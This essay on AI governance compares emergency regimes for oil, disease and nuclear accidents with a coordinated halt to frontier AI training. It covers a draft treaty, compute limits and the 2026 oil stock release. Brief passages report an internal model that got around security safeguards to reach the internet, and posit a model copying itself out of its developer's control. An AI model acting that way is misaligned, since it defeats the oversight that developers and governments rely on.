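# How emergency-response regimes differ from a coordinated halt to AI training

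## Why emergency regimes are cited as models for an AI halt

In a coordinated halt to AI training, all the main developers and the states that host them would agree to stop making the most capable AI models more capable. No such agreement exists. Some researchers argue that governments should build the means to carry out a halt now and decide later whether to use them. Writers who want the world to be ready for an AI emergency often point to existing emergency arrangements in other fields. Oil importers hold reserves for a supply crisis, countries report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), and states must warn their neighbours of nuclear accidents.

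Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A training run is the computation that produces a model or makes one more capable, and a frontier run uses many thousands of specialised chips. Compute means those chips and the processing time on them. A regime is a standing set of international rules and bodies for one kind of problem, and a trigger is the event, measurement or decision that starts an agreed response. In an office fire plan, the wardens, exits and drills are the regime and the alarm is the trigger.

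### The off switch

The best-known version of the build-first proposal comes from *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and think that AI systems much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. They want a halt that could last decades and would cover both the training and the use of dangerous systems. They accept that the political will for this is missing, so they mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt".

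Barnett and Scher call that option an off switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI work worldwide. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. The switch could have several settings, for halts of different lengths or for different kinds of AI work. Barnett and Scher do not specify when it should be used. A small disaster might serve as a warning, but MIRI's *Summary* of the argument, from April 2026, points out that a catastrophe could happen without one, so governments might have to act before any warning.

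MIRI argues for starting early because it expects the infrastructure to take years to build, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds that tracking the world's AI hardware will get harder with delay. Compute is currently convenient to control because training needs many chips, inspectors can find and count them, and few companies make them. Barnett and Scher warn that this could change if better algorithms cut the number of chips a dangerous model needs, or if more countries learn to make their own.

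Barnett and Scher say the capacity to halt AI training "should be uncontroversial", even among people who doubt the danger. Building an off switch doesn't commit anyone to using it, and the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Their claim seems right when limited to the ability to stop, because someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can still want that ability.

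The means are more controversial. According to *Technical Requirements*, every plan it examined needs substantial control over compute, through chip tracking, monitoring of data centres or limits on manufacturing. Companies and states would have to accept these intrusions from the first day, whether or not a halt ever came. Barnett and Scher concede that governments could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, but they think careful design and multilateral enforcement can reduce that risk. They also say the hardest obstacle to building one is getting buy-in from key decision makers, which is hard to reconcile with the description "uncontroversial".

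The idea has nonetheless spread beyond MIRI. Malo Bourgon of MIRI proposed it to a Canadian parliamentary committee and stressed that building the off switch would not mean shutting down AI development (testimony on openparliament.ca). In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", by the count in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague, and asking for tools to "pace" development is weaker than asking for an off switch. Under both proposals, the tools would be developed before any decision to use them.

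### Three regimes that stand ready

The International Energy Agency (IEA) dates from 1974, the year after an oil crisis. It has 32 members, and those that import more oil than they export must hold stocks worth at least 90 days of net imports. A severe supply disruption, actual or threatened, triggers the emergency process. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, agency staff estimate the lost supply and the spare supply available, and consultations should take only a couple of days. If members agree to act, they divide the effort in proportion to their oil consumption. They usually release stocks but can also restrain demand. On 11 March 2026, after war in the Middle East cut exports through the Strait of Hormuz, members agreed unanimously to offer 400 million barrels in the sixth and largest of these collective actions (IEA, 2026).

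For disease, the International Health Regulations (IHR) bind 196 countries. Each must be able to detect outbreaks and assess them using a decision procedure annexed to the treaty. Under Article 6, in the text from the Council of the EU, a state must notify WHO of anything that may be an international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Governments must also verify reports that WHO picks up from unofficial sources, as WHO's *International Health Regulations* page explains. WHO's Director-General, with advice from outside experts, can then declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) and recommend measures. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* stresses that these recommendations are not binding.

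The nuclear regime is narrower. States adopted the Early Notification Convention in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it took effect a month later. It has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. It covers accidents that could send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. Article 2 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* obliges the state concerned to notify "forthwith" the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and safeguards. That state must give the nature, time and place of the accident and follow up with information that helps others limit the harm, but the convention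 does not oblige any state to shut a reactor.

### Who borrows from them

Barnett and Scher's historical examples are bans on biological weapons and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, though they list emergency plans in other fields as a subject for research. Most of the direct borrowing from emergency regimes comes from people working on incident reporting and crisis response. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report with co-leads from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, presents the nuclear accident conventions and the IHR as references for AI institutions. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, cites aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance to support prompt reporting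 of AI incidents.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, draws on emergency regimes in more detail. The leading AI companies publish safety policies that require them to add safeguards or withhold a model after certain test results. These policies aim at prevention, and each company's triggers apply only within that company. Mengesha's "coordination gap" is that if prevention failed, the companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would have to work out a joint response during the crisis, without knowing how the others reason.

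Mengesha looks for remedies in nuclear safety, outbreak rules and critical infrastructure protection, and finds that all three use advance commitments to notify and coordinate, compatible procedures, and standing forums. The deadlines in the International Health Regulations get a warning to everyone while the facts are still uncertain. The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear incidents lets officials in different countries understand how severe an event is without first arguing over terminology.

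The AI equivalent would be a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further. Each company or agency would file a plan in advance saying what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Regulators could reward good plans with access to public compute, and companies and agencies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plans were met.

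Mengesha does not propose a halt, although a filed plan could include one. Mengesha also acknowledges that the precedents have limits. AI harms often lack clear boundaries. The older regimes improved through decades of practice, which may not be possible with AI. Global coordination looks unrealistic while major powers mistrust each other, so Mengesha would begin with domestic or bilateral registries. Preparedness benefits many people, but the burden falls on whoever must slow down or pay for standby capacity.

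The evidence Mengesha cites raises a further difficulty. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran experimental games in which players had to invest together to avert a climate catastrophe, and cooperation collapsed when the players did not know where the danger threshold lay. An AI company can learn from a registry what its rivals plan to do, but not how close the danger is.

### Coordination and restraint

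In a coordination problem, each party wants to do its part if it expects the others to do theirs. For example, if it takes four people to move a stalled car, each passer-by will push if the others do, but nobody wants to push alone. All they need is for someone to count to three.

In a restraint problem, each party gains by continuing whatever the others do, though all prefer that everyone stop. Suppose a village shares a well in a drought. Every household would rather that all garden watering stopped than that the well ran dry, but each gains by watering its own garden because one garden barely lowers the water. A signal for everyone to stop at once would not help. The village has to find out who waters at night and give them a reason to stop.

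Axios describes the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, the textbook name for a restraint problem, and reports a growing view among them that no single lab can slow down alone. That view fits a company that would gladly stop if its rivals did, as well as one that would use its rivals' pause to get ahead. The employees' letter, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is ambiguous in the same way because it describes competitive pressure on companies and countries not to slow "unilaterally". Shared triggers, hotlines and drills could be nearly enough to get the first kind of company to stop. The second would also have to expect that it would be caught cheating and would lose more than it gained.

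### When an analogy holds

Disputes over historical models are common in AI governance, and the nuclear model has received the most systematic study. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The analogy misleads most easily when someone copies a whole institution, and the standard example is the proposal for an "IAEA for AI". Nuclear inspectors deal with physical material, while AI software is diffuse and changes fast. Private companies also dominate AI development, and no event has produced agreement about AI's dangers comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima.

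Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite such differences. Nuclear history supplies concepts, widens the range of policies that people will discuss, and offers warnings about what fails. Working through the mismatches can also teach more about controlling AI than the slogan "an IAEA for AI" does. For example, because software is so hard to inspect, several researchers turned to chips as the closest thing AI has to uranium, because both are physical inputs with concentrated supply chains. The match is partial, since chips give off no radiation to detect, and releasing a trained model creates a proliferation risk with no direct nuclear parallel.

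A lesson from an emergency regime carries over to an AI halt only if what made it work there is also present in the halt.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of applying an emergency regime's rule to AI. The International Health Regulations (IHR) require countries to report certain diseases, including smallpox, however few the cases. That works because doctors can identify the disease and a single case is already alarming. Gomez and colleagues built a similar list for AI, with immediate escalation if a model assists with weapons of mass destruction, if someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or if a developer loses control. Developers can often observe such events before any harm follows, so the rule can be applied to them.

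They then tested their full set of criteria on ten incidents. The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. Psychological harm from chatbots was much harder to identify. OpenAI had estimated that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but this harm has no first case and no end. They could identify it only by pooling many minor interactions, and an alarm for a permanent condition would ring constantly or never. The smallpox rule therefore works for stolen weights but not for slow harm to a large population.

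A serious objection to using emergency regimes as models for a halt is that they mostly coordinate actions the participants welcome, against crises they can see. Governments want more oil on the market when tankers stop sailing, and they want to be told about a reactor leak upwind. A halt would ask companies and states to give up something valuable because of a danger whose size experts dispute. Barnett and Scher concede part of this. They find "no perfect historical analogies" because the technologies that states have banned often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to bring large financial and military gains well before the point at which its development must stop.

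Each regime imposes more than one kind of duty, which the objection overlooks. The International Energy Agency's emergency measures include driving restrictions and fuel rationing as well as stock releases. A government that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and travellers, and the stated aims of the International Health Regulations include avoiding unnecessary interference with both. A state that reports a nuclear accident reveals its own failure. These are the duties that resemble a halt, and there is a record of how governments behaved when they had to carry them out.

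## What a training halt would ask of companies and states

How closely a halt would resemble fuel rationing or outbreak reporting depends on its terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed public version, a draft treaty. Barnett and Scher, who proposed the off switch, are two of its four authors. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. The paper describes the treaty's numerical limits as best guesses.

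### The draft treaty, step by step

The treaty starts with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, subject to a veto by either country. Other states would join over time, and a few might get seats on the Council.

Scher and colleagues want every country to join eventually because they don't think a smaller halt would last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The main incentive to join is access to AI chips, which members could own and run under supervision. Members would normally refuse to sell chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the agreement.

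The treaty would limit training runs by how many floating-point operations (FLOP) they use, where one FLOP is a single calculation on a chip. It would ban any run of more than 10^24 FLOP, which is a trillion trillion. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, so companies couldn't keep making large improvements to them.

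The proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would push new training back below the level developers had reached by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. On that trend, a model trained at the limit in December 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with four times as much computation in August 2025, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. The draft's safety margin has therefore probably gone. Governments adopting the draft now would need a lower limit, or would have to accept more capable new models than it was meant to allow.

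The proposal would limit the amount of computation used to train a model. Limiting the model's abilities would be preferable, according to the proposal, but nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the paper's calculation, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, the banned level. A cluster of 100,000 running at the same efficiency would reach the banned level in under three hours, which is why the treaty focuses so heavily on finding large clusters.

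Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would monitor how operators used the chips, and if they couldn't rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Monitoring would extend to chip factories, and the Council could cap annual production so that no country built up a surplus for a breakout, an attempt to resume forbidden work ahead of everyone else.

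The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers get around a limit on computation. The restrictions cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue if it did not advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

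Suspicious sites are subject to challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. Each inspection needs the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The two countries would therefore rely heavily on their own intelligence services to watch each other.

A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order more monitoring, require the member to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that a state was violating the limits in order to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb that state's facilities, even if the state had never signed. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The paper cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear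 sites in June 2025 as a precedent. None of the three emergency regimes authorises force.

The treaty has no end date. One condition for lifting the restrictions might be that alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, has a years-long record of solving problems. Scher and colleagues say this could take decades. They think a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially, but they aren't confident it would be enough. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but only after surrendering or disabling its large clusters.

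### A lighter design: waiting before the next step

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. But he does want the leading companies to slow down, and in November 2026 he outlined a US law that would require them to.

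The best-known part is that a company would wait after training a significantly more capable model before using it to help build the next one. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Anthropic's staff may still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the plan.

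A company under this rule gives up much less than it would under the treaty. It keeps its chips, researchers and older models, and can still use all three to prepare the next model. During the wait, it loses only the extra help the newest model would have given.

That also limits what the wait can achieve. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the rule in a simulation of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were small because research continued with the best model already in use, which was nearly as helpful as the new one. The figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but the mechanism seems sound.

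Another of Amodei's five principles would be much closer to a halt. Parekh describes it as capability thresholds beyond which companies could not train or deploy models without matching gains in safety and security. Government agencies or licensed testers could also block a company's internal training. Under such a law, a company might have to stop for months, but only if its own safety work fell behind. The treaty's ban would apply to every developer, regardless of its safety work.

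A rule of this kind spares companies that meet the standard, so it should face less resistance than a general ban. It also depends on tests good enough to show when a model has crossed a threshold. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can know before training whether a model will cross one, and if a test after training shows that it has, the dangerous model already exists.

### What companies would lose

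Small delays have already given companies some idea of the burdens of slowing down. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from very large datasets, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and that some launches were delayed. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies acknowledge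 that slowing down hurts their competitive position.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Losing that time would weaken a company's position relative to its rivals, but this loss would mostly disappear in a coordinated halt that everyone obeyed. Each company would still lose the income it expected from better models. For a company whose spending assumes rapid growth, that income could be most of its future value.

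Existing models would offset some of these losses. A frontier model now loses much of its appeal when a better one comes out. Under the treaty, no competitor could legally catch up by training a model above the limit, so the companies that already owned the strongest models would keep their advantage. A developer about to overtake the leaders would lose the most, since it would have paid for the chips but would have no comparable model to sell.

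Investors reacted surprisingly mildly to Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, having dipped below their initial price of $83 a week earlier. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reported the jump. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders could still expect the next model to start training in January, which they could not do under a halt of unknown length. Scher and colleagues list costs to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks of their treaty but do not estimate them.

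A halt would also force many specialists in training frontier models to change field, and governments would monitor where they went. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work after the Cold War. Similar payments to AI researchers would cost little compared with the chips, and would reduce the temptation to work for someone outside the treaty.

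### What states and users would lose

The United States would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. In Parekh's summary, Amodei says the lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, but American officials who expect AI to decide future wars may value those months highly. The country would also have to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres and accept that some secrets could leak. The treaty allows less intrusive checks at sensitive military and intelligence sites, but those sites would still have to show that they weren't training forbidden models.

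China would give up its chance to catch up in AI and, less obviously, in chips. Its chip industry is still emerging, and the ban on better chip designs and manufacturing methods would keep it behind the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. A rule with identical terms for China and the United States would therefore preserve an advantage for America's suppliers, and Chinese negotiators would probably ask for something in return.

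Other states have less to lose because few of them host frontier developers. But they would lose control over decisions, since the Council could amend the treaty without their consent. Governments might also have to pay compensation, as the US Constitution would require if the government seized privately owned chips to consolidate them.

Users would keep the models they have but lose the improvements that further training would have brought. Amodei expects those to include progress in medicine, science and poverty reduction, and thinks capable AI will be among the best defences against other people's misuse of AI. Users would lose less if many of these benefits could come from applying existing models better, rather than from more capable general-purpose ones. They would lose little in a halt of a few months either way, but over decades the loss could be enormous.

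### The monthly cost of an idle cluster

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale for one part of the cost, the hardware. It uses the prices in the draft treaty and some simplifying assumptions:

- **Size:** the developer owns 100,000 H100s, which is large enough that intelligence agencies could easily find the site.
- **Price:** each chip cost $31,250, from the figure of $500,000 for 16. The cluster cost $3.125 billion, leaving out buildings and other equipment.
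- **Lifetime:** the chips are useful for four years and lose value evenly. Scher and colleagues say only that AI chips typically last a few years.
- **Other costs:** interest on the purchase and the electricity saved by switching off are both ignored.

Spreading $3.125 billion over a four-year life gives about $65 million for each month the cluster is idle. The figure is $87 million with a three-year life and $52 million with a five-year life. With a four-year life, a six-week delay would cost about $90 million if the developer found no other use for the chips.

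The developer could probably find other work for the chips, because they can also run existing models for paying customers. If income from this work, after running costs, covered 80% of the chips' loss of value, the monthly loss would fall from $65 million to $13 million. If it covered half, the loss would be about $33 million. Both percentages are assumptions. A developer with more customers than it could serve might lose nothing on the hardware. But in a coordinated halt, every developer would move chips from training to serving at once, which would probably lower the price of computing time.

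Training needs much faster connections between chips than serving does, so inspectors could allow a cluster to run if its operator slowed the connections down. If they couldn't verify how the chips were being used, the chips would have to stay off and the full $65 million would apply. Scher and colleagues think chips with reliable built-in monitoring are probably two to five years away. Until then, the number of idle clusters could depend on the number of trained inspectors.

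The calculation leaves out the largest loss, which is the profit the developer expected from its models. The developer has already paid for the chips, so a halt takes away the return on them rather than adding a new expense. A developer that spends $3 billion on a training cluster expects the resulting models to earn more than that, perhaps many times more. The $65 million is therefore closer to a minimum for what the developer hoped to gain each month than to an estimate of its total loss.

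### What would keep running

During a halt to frontier training, people could keep using existing versions of ChatGPT and similar services, and companies could build new products on them. Small training runs could continue without permission. The technical body could approve larger ones, even above the 10^24 limit, for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. Factories could keep making AI chips under monitoring, and the system would not cover ordinary phones and computers. The rules would hardly affect hobbyists, since very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips.

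This permissive approach to existing models made more sense in 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to help much in building superintelligence. They warned that once models could substantially automate AI research, a halt would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Constantin reported that by November 2026 Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The Straits Times reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

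Scher and colleagues' reasoning implies that a halt starting now would need checks on what people ask existing models to do. They consider this much harder than checking for new training, and possibly infeasible if models become capable enough. The checks would also intrude on ordinary customers and could reduce the income from existing models that was supposed to offset part of the cost of stopping.

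## Oil: the emergency stock release of March 2026

The oil regime had its largest test in 2026. War broke out on 28 February between Iran and the United States and Israel, and tanker traffic almost stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About 20 million barrels of crude oil and refined fuel passed through the strait each day in 2025, around a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. By 11 March, exports were below a tenth of pre-war levels, according to the IEA, and producers across the Gulf were closing wells because they had few other ways to ship their oil.

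That day, 11 days into the war, all 32 IEA members agreed to the 400-million-barrel release, which they had met to discuss the day before. Anyone could see that the tankers had stopped, so no government needed convincing that there was an emergency.

The release was very large by the IEA's standards but small relative to the lost supply. It equalled 20 days of normal oil traffic through Hormuz, or about four days of world oil consumption. The Associated Press' *IEA says emergency oil stocks could be tapped again if needed* (2026) reports that Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, called the release a "buffer for now" that had helped restrain prices, and that Brent crude, the international benchmark, was still above $100 a barrel. Prices might have gone higher without the release, but Birol's statement is not strong evidence of how much higher.

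Delivering the oil took far longer than deciding to release it. Members had released about 290 million barrels by 22 July, according to the energy news site ENGINE (2026), and about 330 million by 15 October, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). The average rate was 2.2 million barrels a day up to July and less than half a million a day from then to mid-October.

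On 15 October the IEA's Governing Board, on which every member sits, agreed to release the remaining 100 million barrels or so promptly, and to release more than 20 million barrels of diesel as soon as possible. The total would pass 400 million barrels because some members had released, or intended to release, more than they first promised. By then the crisis was easing, though diesel was still short. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reported that world oil supply exceeded demand in October for the first time since the war began, and that the IEA expected a surplus for the fourth quarter.

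### How a release works

The IEA has no oil of its own to release. It coordinates, and each government decides how to supply its part. A government that holds public stocks can sell or lend them. Where the law makes companies hold the stocks, the government lowers the legal minimum, which frees the companies to sell the difference. Countries with oil fields can count extra production instead. A list of national contributions from the IEA (2026) shows how much these choices varied:

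| Member | Pledge (million barrels) | Where the oil comes from |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | Public stocks, all crude oil |
| Japan | 79.8 | 54.0 from public stocks, 25.8 from company stocks |
| Canada | 23.6 | Extra production |
| Germany | 19.5 | Public stocks |
| Italy | 10.0 | Company stocks, all refined products |
| Luxembourg | 0.1 | Company stocks |

Members' pledges exceeded 400 million barrels from the start, totaling 426 million. The United States accounted for 40% of the total and Japan for nearly a fifth. The list of pledges doesn't include Slovakia or Switzerland, although both belong to the IEA and the decision was unanimous.

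The March decision also let each member release oil on a schedule that suited its national circumstances, and each sent the agency its own plan. According to a first summary of those plans from the IEA (2026), members in Asia and Oceania would start immediately, and members in Europe and the Americas would start from the end of March. The United States shipped its first oil earlier, on 20 March.

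This freedom made it easy for governments to agree, but it made it hard to tell which were late. On 29 September the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, complained that several European members had released "only a fraction" of what they had pledged. The U.S. Department of Energy's statement, *The United States Energy Department Continues Execution of Strategic Reserve Release Commitments* (2026), did not name the countries or give figures for them.

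The published totals allow a rough check. The United States had awarded contracts for about 133 million barrels by then and planned to deliver the last 40 million or so in November and December, so about 40 million of the 100 million barrels still outstanding in mid-October were American. If the United States had delivered the rest of its oil, the other members had supplied about 197 million of the 254 million barrels they pledged, or 78%. If Japan had also delivered in full, the remaining members had supplied about two-thirds of what they pledged. Some European governments may well have been far behind, especially as others had exceeded their pledges, but the group as a whole had done much better than Wright's phrase suggests.

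### What the United States got for its oil

The United States lent its oil to companies, which must return it later with extra barrels on top. One loan, announced on 11 May in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awards Contracts from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026), worked like this:

- **Lent:** 53.3 million barrels.
- **Premium:** 15.1 million barrels, or about 28% of the amount lent.
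- **Due back:** 68.4 million barrels.

A company that borrowed one million barrels has to return about 1.28 million. It will accept this if it expects oil to be much cheaper when the loan falls due. Suppose oil costs $100 a barrel now and the company expects to pay $78 then. Buying 1.28 barrels at $78 costs about $100, so the company breaks even, ignoring transport and storage. If the price falls below $78, it makes a profit.

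The average premium rose as the department lent more oil. In the first round, it lent 45.2 million barrels and was to get 55 million back, a premium of about 22%, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Begins Delivering SPR Barrels at Record Speeds* (2026). The premium averaged 24% across roughly the first 80 million barrels, according to the department's *Energy Department Issues RFP to Continue Swift Execution* (2026). The last awards came on 29 October. Companies now owe more than 216 million barrels for the 172 million lent, a premium of about 26%, and will begin returning them early in 2027. The department's October announcement, *Energy Department Awards Contracts from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026), values the 44 million extra barrels at more than $4 billion.

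That valuation is probably too high. It implies a price of just over $90 a barrel, and companies agreed to the premium because they expected prices to fall. The government could have made a similar gain by selling oil at the high price and buying it back at the low one. But a loan refills the reserve without a new purchase, so the United States helped calm the market and should end up with more oil than it started with.

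The Trump administration also had a strong political reason to release oil. American diesel reached a record $6.52 a gallon on 22 September, six weeks before the midterm elections. The Associated Press's *After threatening to ban U.S. exports of diesel fuel* (2026) quotes one analyst's estimate that more diesel from European reserves could lower the American price by 25 to 50 cents within weeks. A government in that position wants other governments to release their stocks, but it has a reason to release its own even if they don't.

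### What the release cost

By October the American reserve had fallen to about 284 million barrels, its lowest level since 1982, and was heading for about 243 million once the last loans went out. Occhino (2026), in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster*, reports that Wright warned that draining it too far could damage the salt caverns that hold the oil. Until the borrowers return their barrels, the United States has less protection against another crisis. Across the IEA, public emergency stocks fell from more than 1.2 billion barrels in March to about 1.1 billion in October.

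Non-members also benefited from the release, without opening reserves of their own. Oil trades on a world market, so a barrel from Texas or Japan helps to hold down the price in Kenya as well. Members went ahead anyway, presumably because they expected enough relief at home to justify using their stocks.

These costs are real but mostly temporary, and the reserves exist to bear them. Governments had bought the oil years earlier to use in a crisis like this one.

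### Export bans

The same crisis also called for countries to refrain from restricting fuel exports. A country that refines fuel can protect its own drivers by banning exports, which keeps fuel at home and lowers the domestic price. Importers then compete for what is left. Brookings' *Export restrictions don't solve scarcity, they redistribute it* points out that such bans cut world supply when importers need it most. Each exporter can gain by restricting sales, even though importers as a group would be better off if none did. An exporter that keeps its market open may have to explain to its voters why fuel is leaving the country.

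On 13 April the heads of the IEA, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank appealed to governments not to hoard energy or restrict exports. Reuters' *IMF, World Bank, IEA urge countries to stop hoarding energy supplies* (2026) reports that Birol said several countries were doing both, but did not name them. None of the three institutions threatened a penalty. International trade rules also did little to prevent export bans. The Lowy Institute's *Export bans wrong way go back* explains that the World Trade Organization prohibits such bans but allows exceptions for essential goods and national security, which governments have exploited.

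By 1 May, China, Russia and South Korea were among the countries restricting fuel exports, according to Bloomberg's *Exxon CEO Says Price Caps, Export Bans Will Worsen Energy Woes* (2026). China and Russia are not IEA members and had made no commitments in March. Russia added further restrictions in the summer, limiting exports of aviation fuel from June and banning diesel exports for most of July. OPIS's *FACTBOX* links the diesel ban to Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian refineries, so the Hormuz crisis was only part of the cause.

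South Korea is the more revealing case because it is an IEA member. It pledged 22.5 million barrels to the joint release, the fourth-largest contribution, but also restricted fuel exports. The pledge was a limited amount of oil from stocks built up for the purpose, while unrestricted exports would have let fuel leave the country during a shortage with no known end. This is only one case, but it shows that a government can contribute to a joint release and still refuse the harder step of keeping exports open.

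Some governments held back from export bans. Australia, an IEA member, joined two non-members, Singapore and Brunei, in calling for energy trade to stay open, and Australia and Singapore committed to a legally binding protocol on essential supplies. Both import much of what they need, some of it from each other, so they stood to lose more if bans spread than they could gain by imposing their own.

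The United States came close to its own ban on diesel exports. In September President Trump said several times that he was considering one, and his administration pressed the European Union, which had come to depend on American diesel, to open its diesel reserves or face a ban. On 2 October the Group of Seven (G7), which includes the United States, Japan and the largest European economies, promised to release 100 million barrels over four months and not to restrict energy exports to one another. Trump then said of the ban, "we were never going to do it".

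The US threat of a harmful export ban seems to have worked, but it achieved less than the headline figure of 100 million barrels implied. It sped up a release that US allies had already promised. France had proposed that European countries release 50 million barrels of diesel, about 17% of the EU's emergency stocks of diesel and similar fuels (The Straits Times, *G-7 countries agree on release of diesel and oil stocks*, 2026). But the 100 million barrels largely matched what members still owed from March. When the IEA endorsed the faster schedule five days later, analysts and some governments doubted that it amounted to new oil (Abnett and Hansen, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*, 2026).

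### Demand cuts, in 2026 and in 1979

Using less oil also helps everyone, and the IEA's emergency rules provide for it. The IEA's *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026) lists ten ways to do so, with estimates of the savings. Working from home three more days a week, where jobs allow it, could cut the oil used by a country's cars by 2% to 6%. Lowering motorway speed limits by 10 km/h could save 1% to 6%. Car sharing and gentler driving could save 5% to 8%, and a strong campaign against business flights could reduce demand for jet fuel by 7% to 15%.

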